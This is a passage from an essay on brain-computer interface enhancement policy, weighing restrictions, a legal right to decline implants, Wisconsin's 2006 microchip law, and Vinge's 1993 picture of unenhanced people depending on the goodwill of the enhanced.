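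The result changes if the implants also make the work more valuable. In this example, the job would have to be worth more than 14 points for both people to gain. A cure for cancer would easily be worth that much, but a slightly faster legal brief would not. The case for restriction is therefore stronger where people mainly compete for position than where they produce something everyone can use. It is also much weaker if people can get around the ban. In *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (2017), Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues called for limits on enhancement but warned that outright bans could push it underground, a warning close to what Vinge told Orban.

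A protected right to decline a brain-computer interface would leave the choice with individuals and try to make either decision one they could live with. Consent means little if refusing leads to unemployment. The right would also preserve a group of people whose thinking machines had not influenced, and whose judgement might be useful when the machines were wrong. Wisconsin set a small precedent in 2006 when it made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. The law's supporters were thinking of tracking tags, and no court has had to decide whether it covers a brain implant.

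Such a law can stop an employer from firing someone who refuses, but it can't make that person as productive as an enhanced coworker. Legislators could go further by reserving some work for unenhanced people or taxing participants to support everyone else. Either measure would take work or income from the participants, who would have to agree to it or lack the power to refuse.

In 1993 Vinge tried to imagine the best possible singularity. In it, people who remained unenhanced would get "benign treatment", and perhaps even "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". But they would have no rights and would depend on the goodwill of the enhanced. A right to decline enhancement would last as long as those who declined still had votes that counted, or did something the enhanced needed.
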